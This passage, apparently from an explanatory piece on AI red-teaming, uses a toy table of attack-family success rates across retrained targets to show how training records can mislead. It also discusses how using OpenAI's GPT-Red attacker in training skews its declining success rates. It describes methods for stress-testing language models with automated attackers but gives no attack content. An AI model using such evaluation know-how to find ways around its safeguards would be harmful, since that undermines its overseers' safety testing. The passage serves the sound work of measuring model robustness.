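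Success rates from a changing target can also be misleading. In the toy example, suppose that after each round of safety training, the success rate of the family the attacker just used falls to 1%. The table shows what would happen if testers saved every attacker and every version of the target, then tried each attacker against each version.

| Attacker | Original target | After first retraining | After second retraining |
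|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, using A | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Round 2, using B | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Round 3, using C | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A record of the training would contain only the three results on the diagonal: 60%, 50% and 5%. The falling rate could mean that the target is becoming safer or that the attacker is becoming worse. The full table makes it possible to distinguish the two. The attacker is the same across each row, and the rows show that retraining fixed A and B but not C. The target is the same throughout the last column, which shows which weakness remains.

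Yun and colleagues' comparison of two attackers on each other's retrained targets is a small version of this table. OpenAI also tests GPT-Red on successive models, and GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each release. Those rates are comparable in that the attacker is the same, but since GPT-5.3, OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each new model. The decline therefore partly measures how well the models have learned to resist this kind of attacker. An attacker not used in their training would give a better estimate of the weaknesses that remain.
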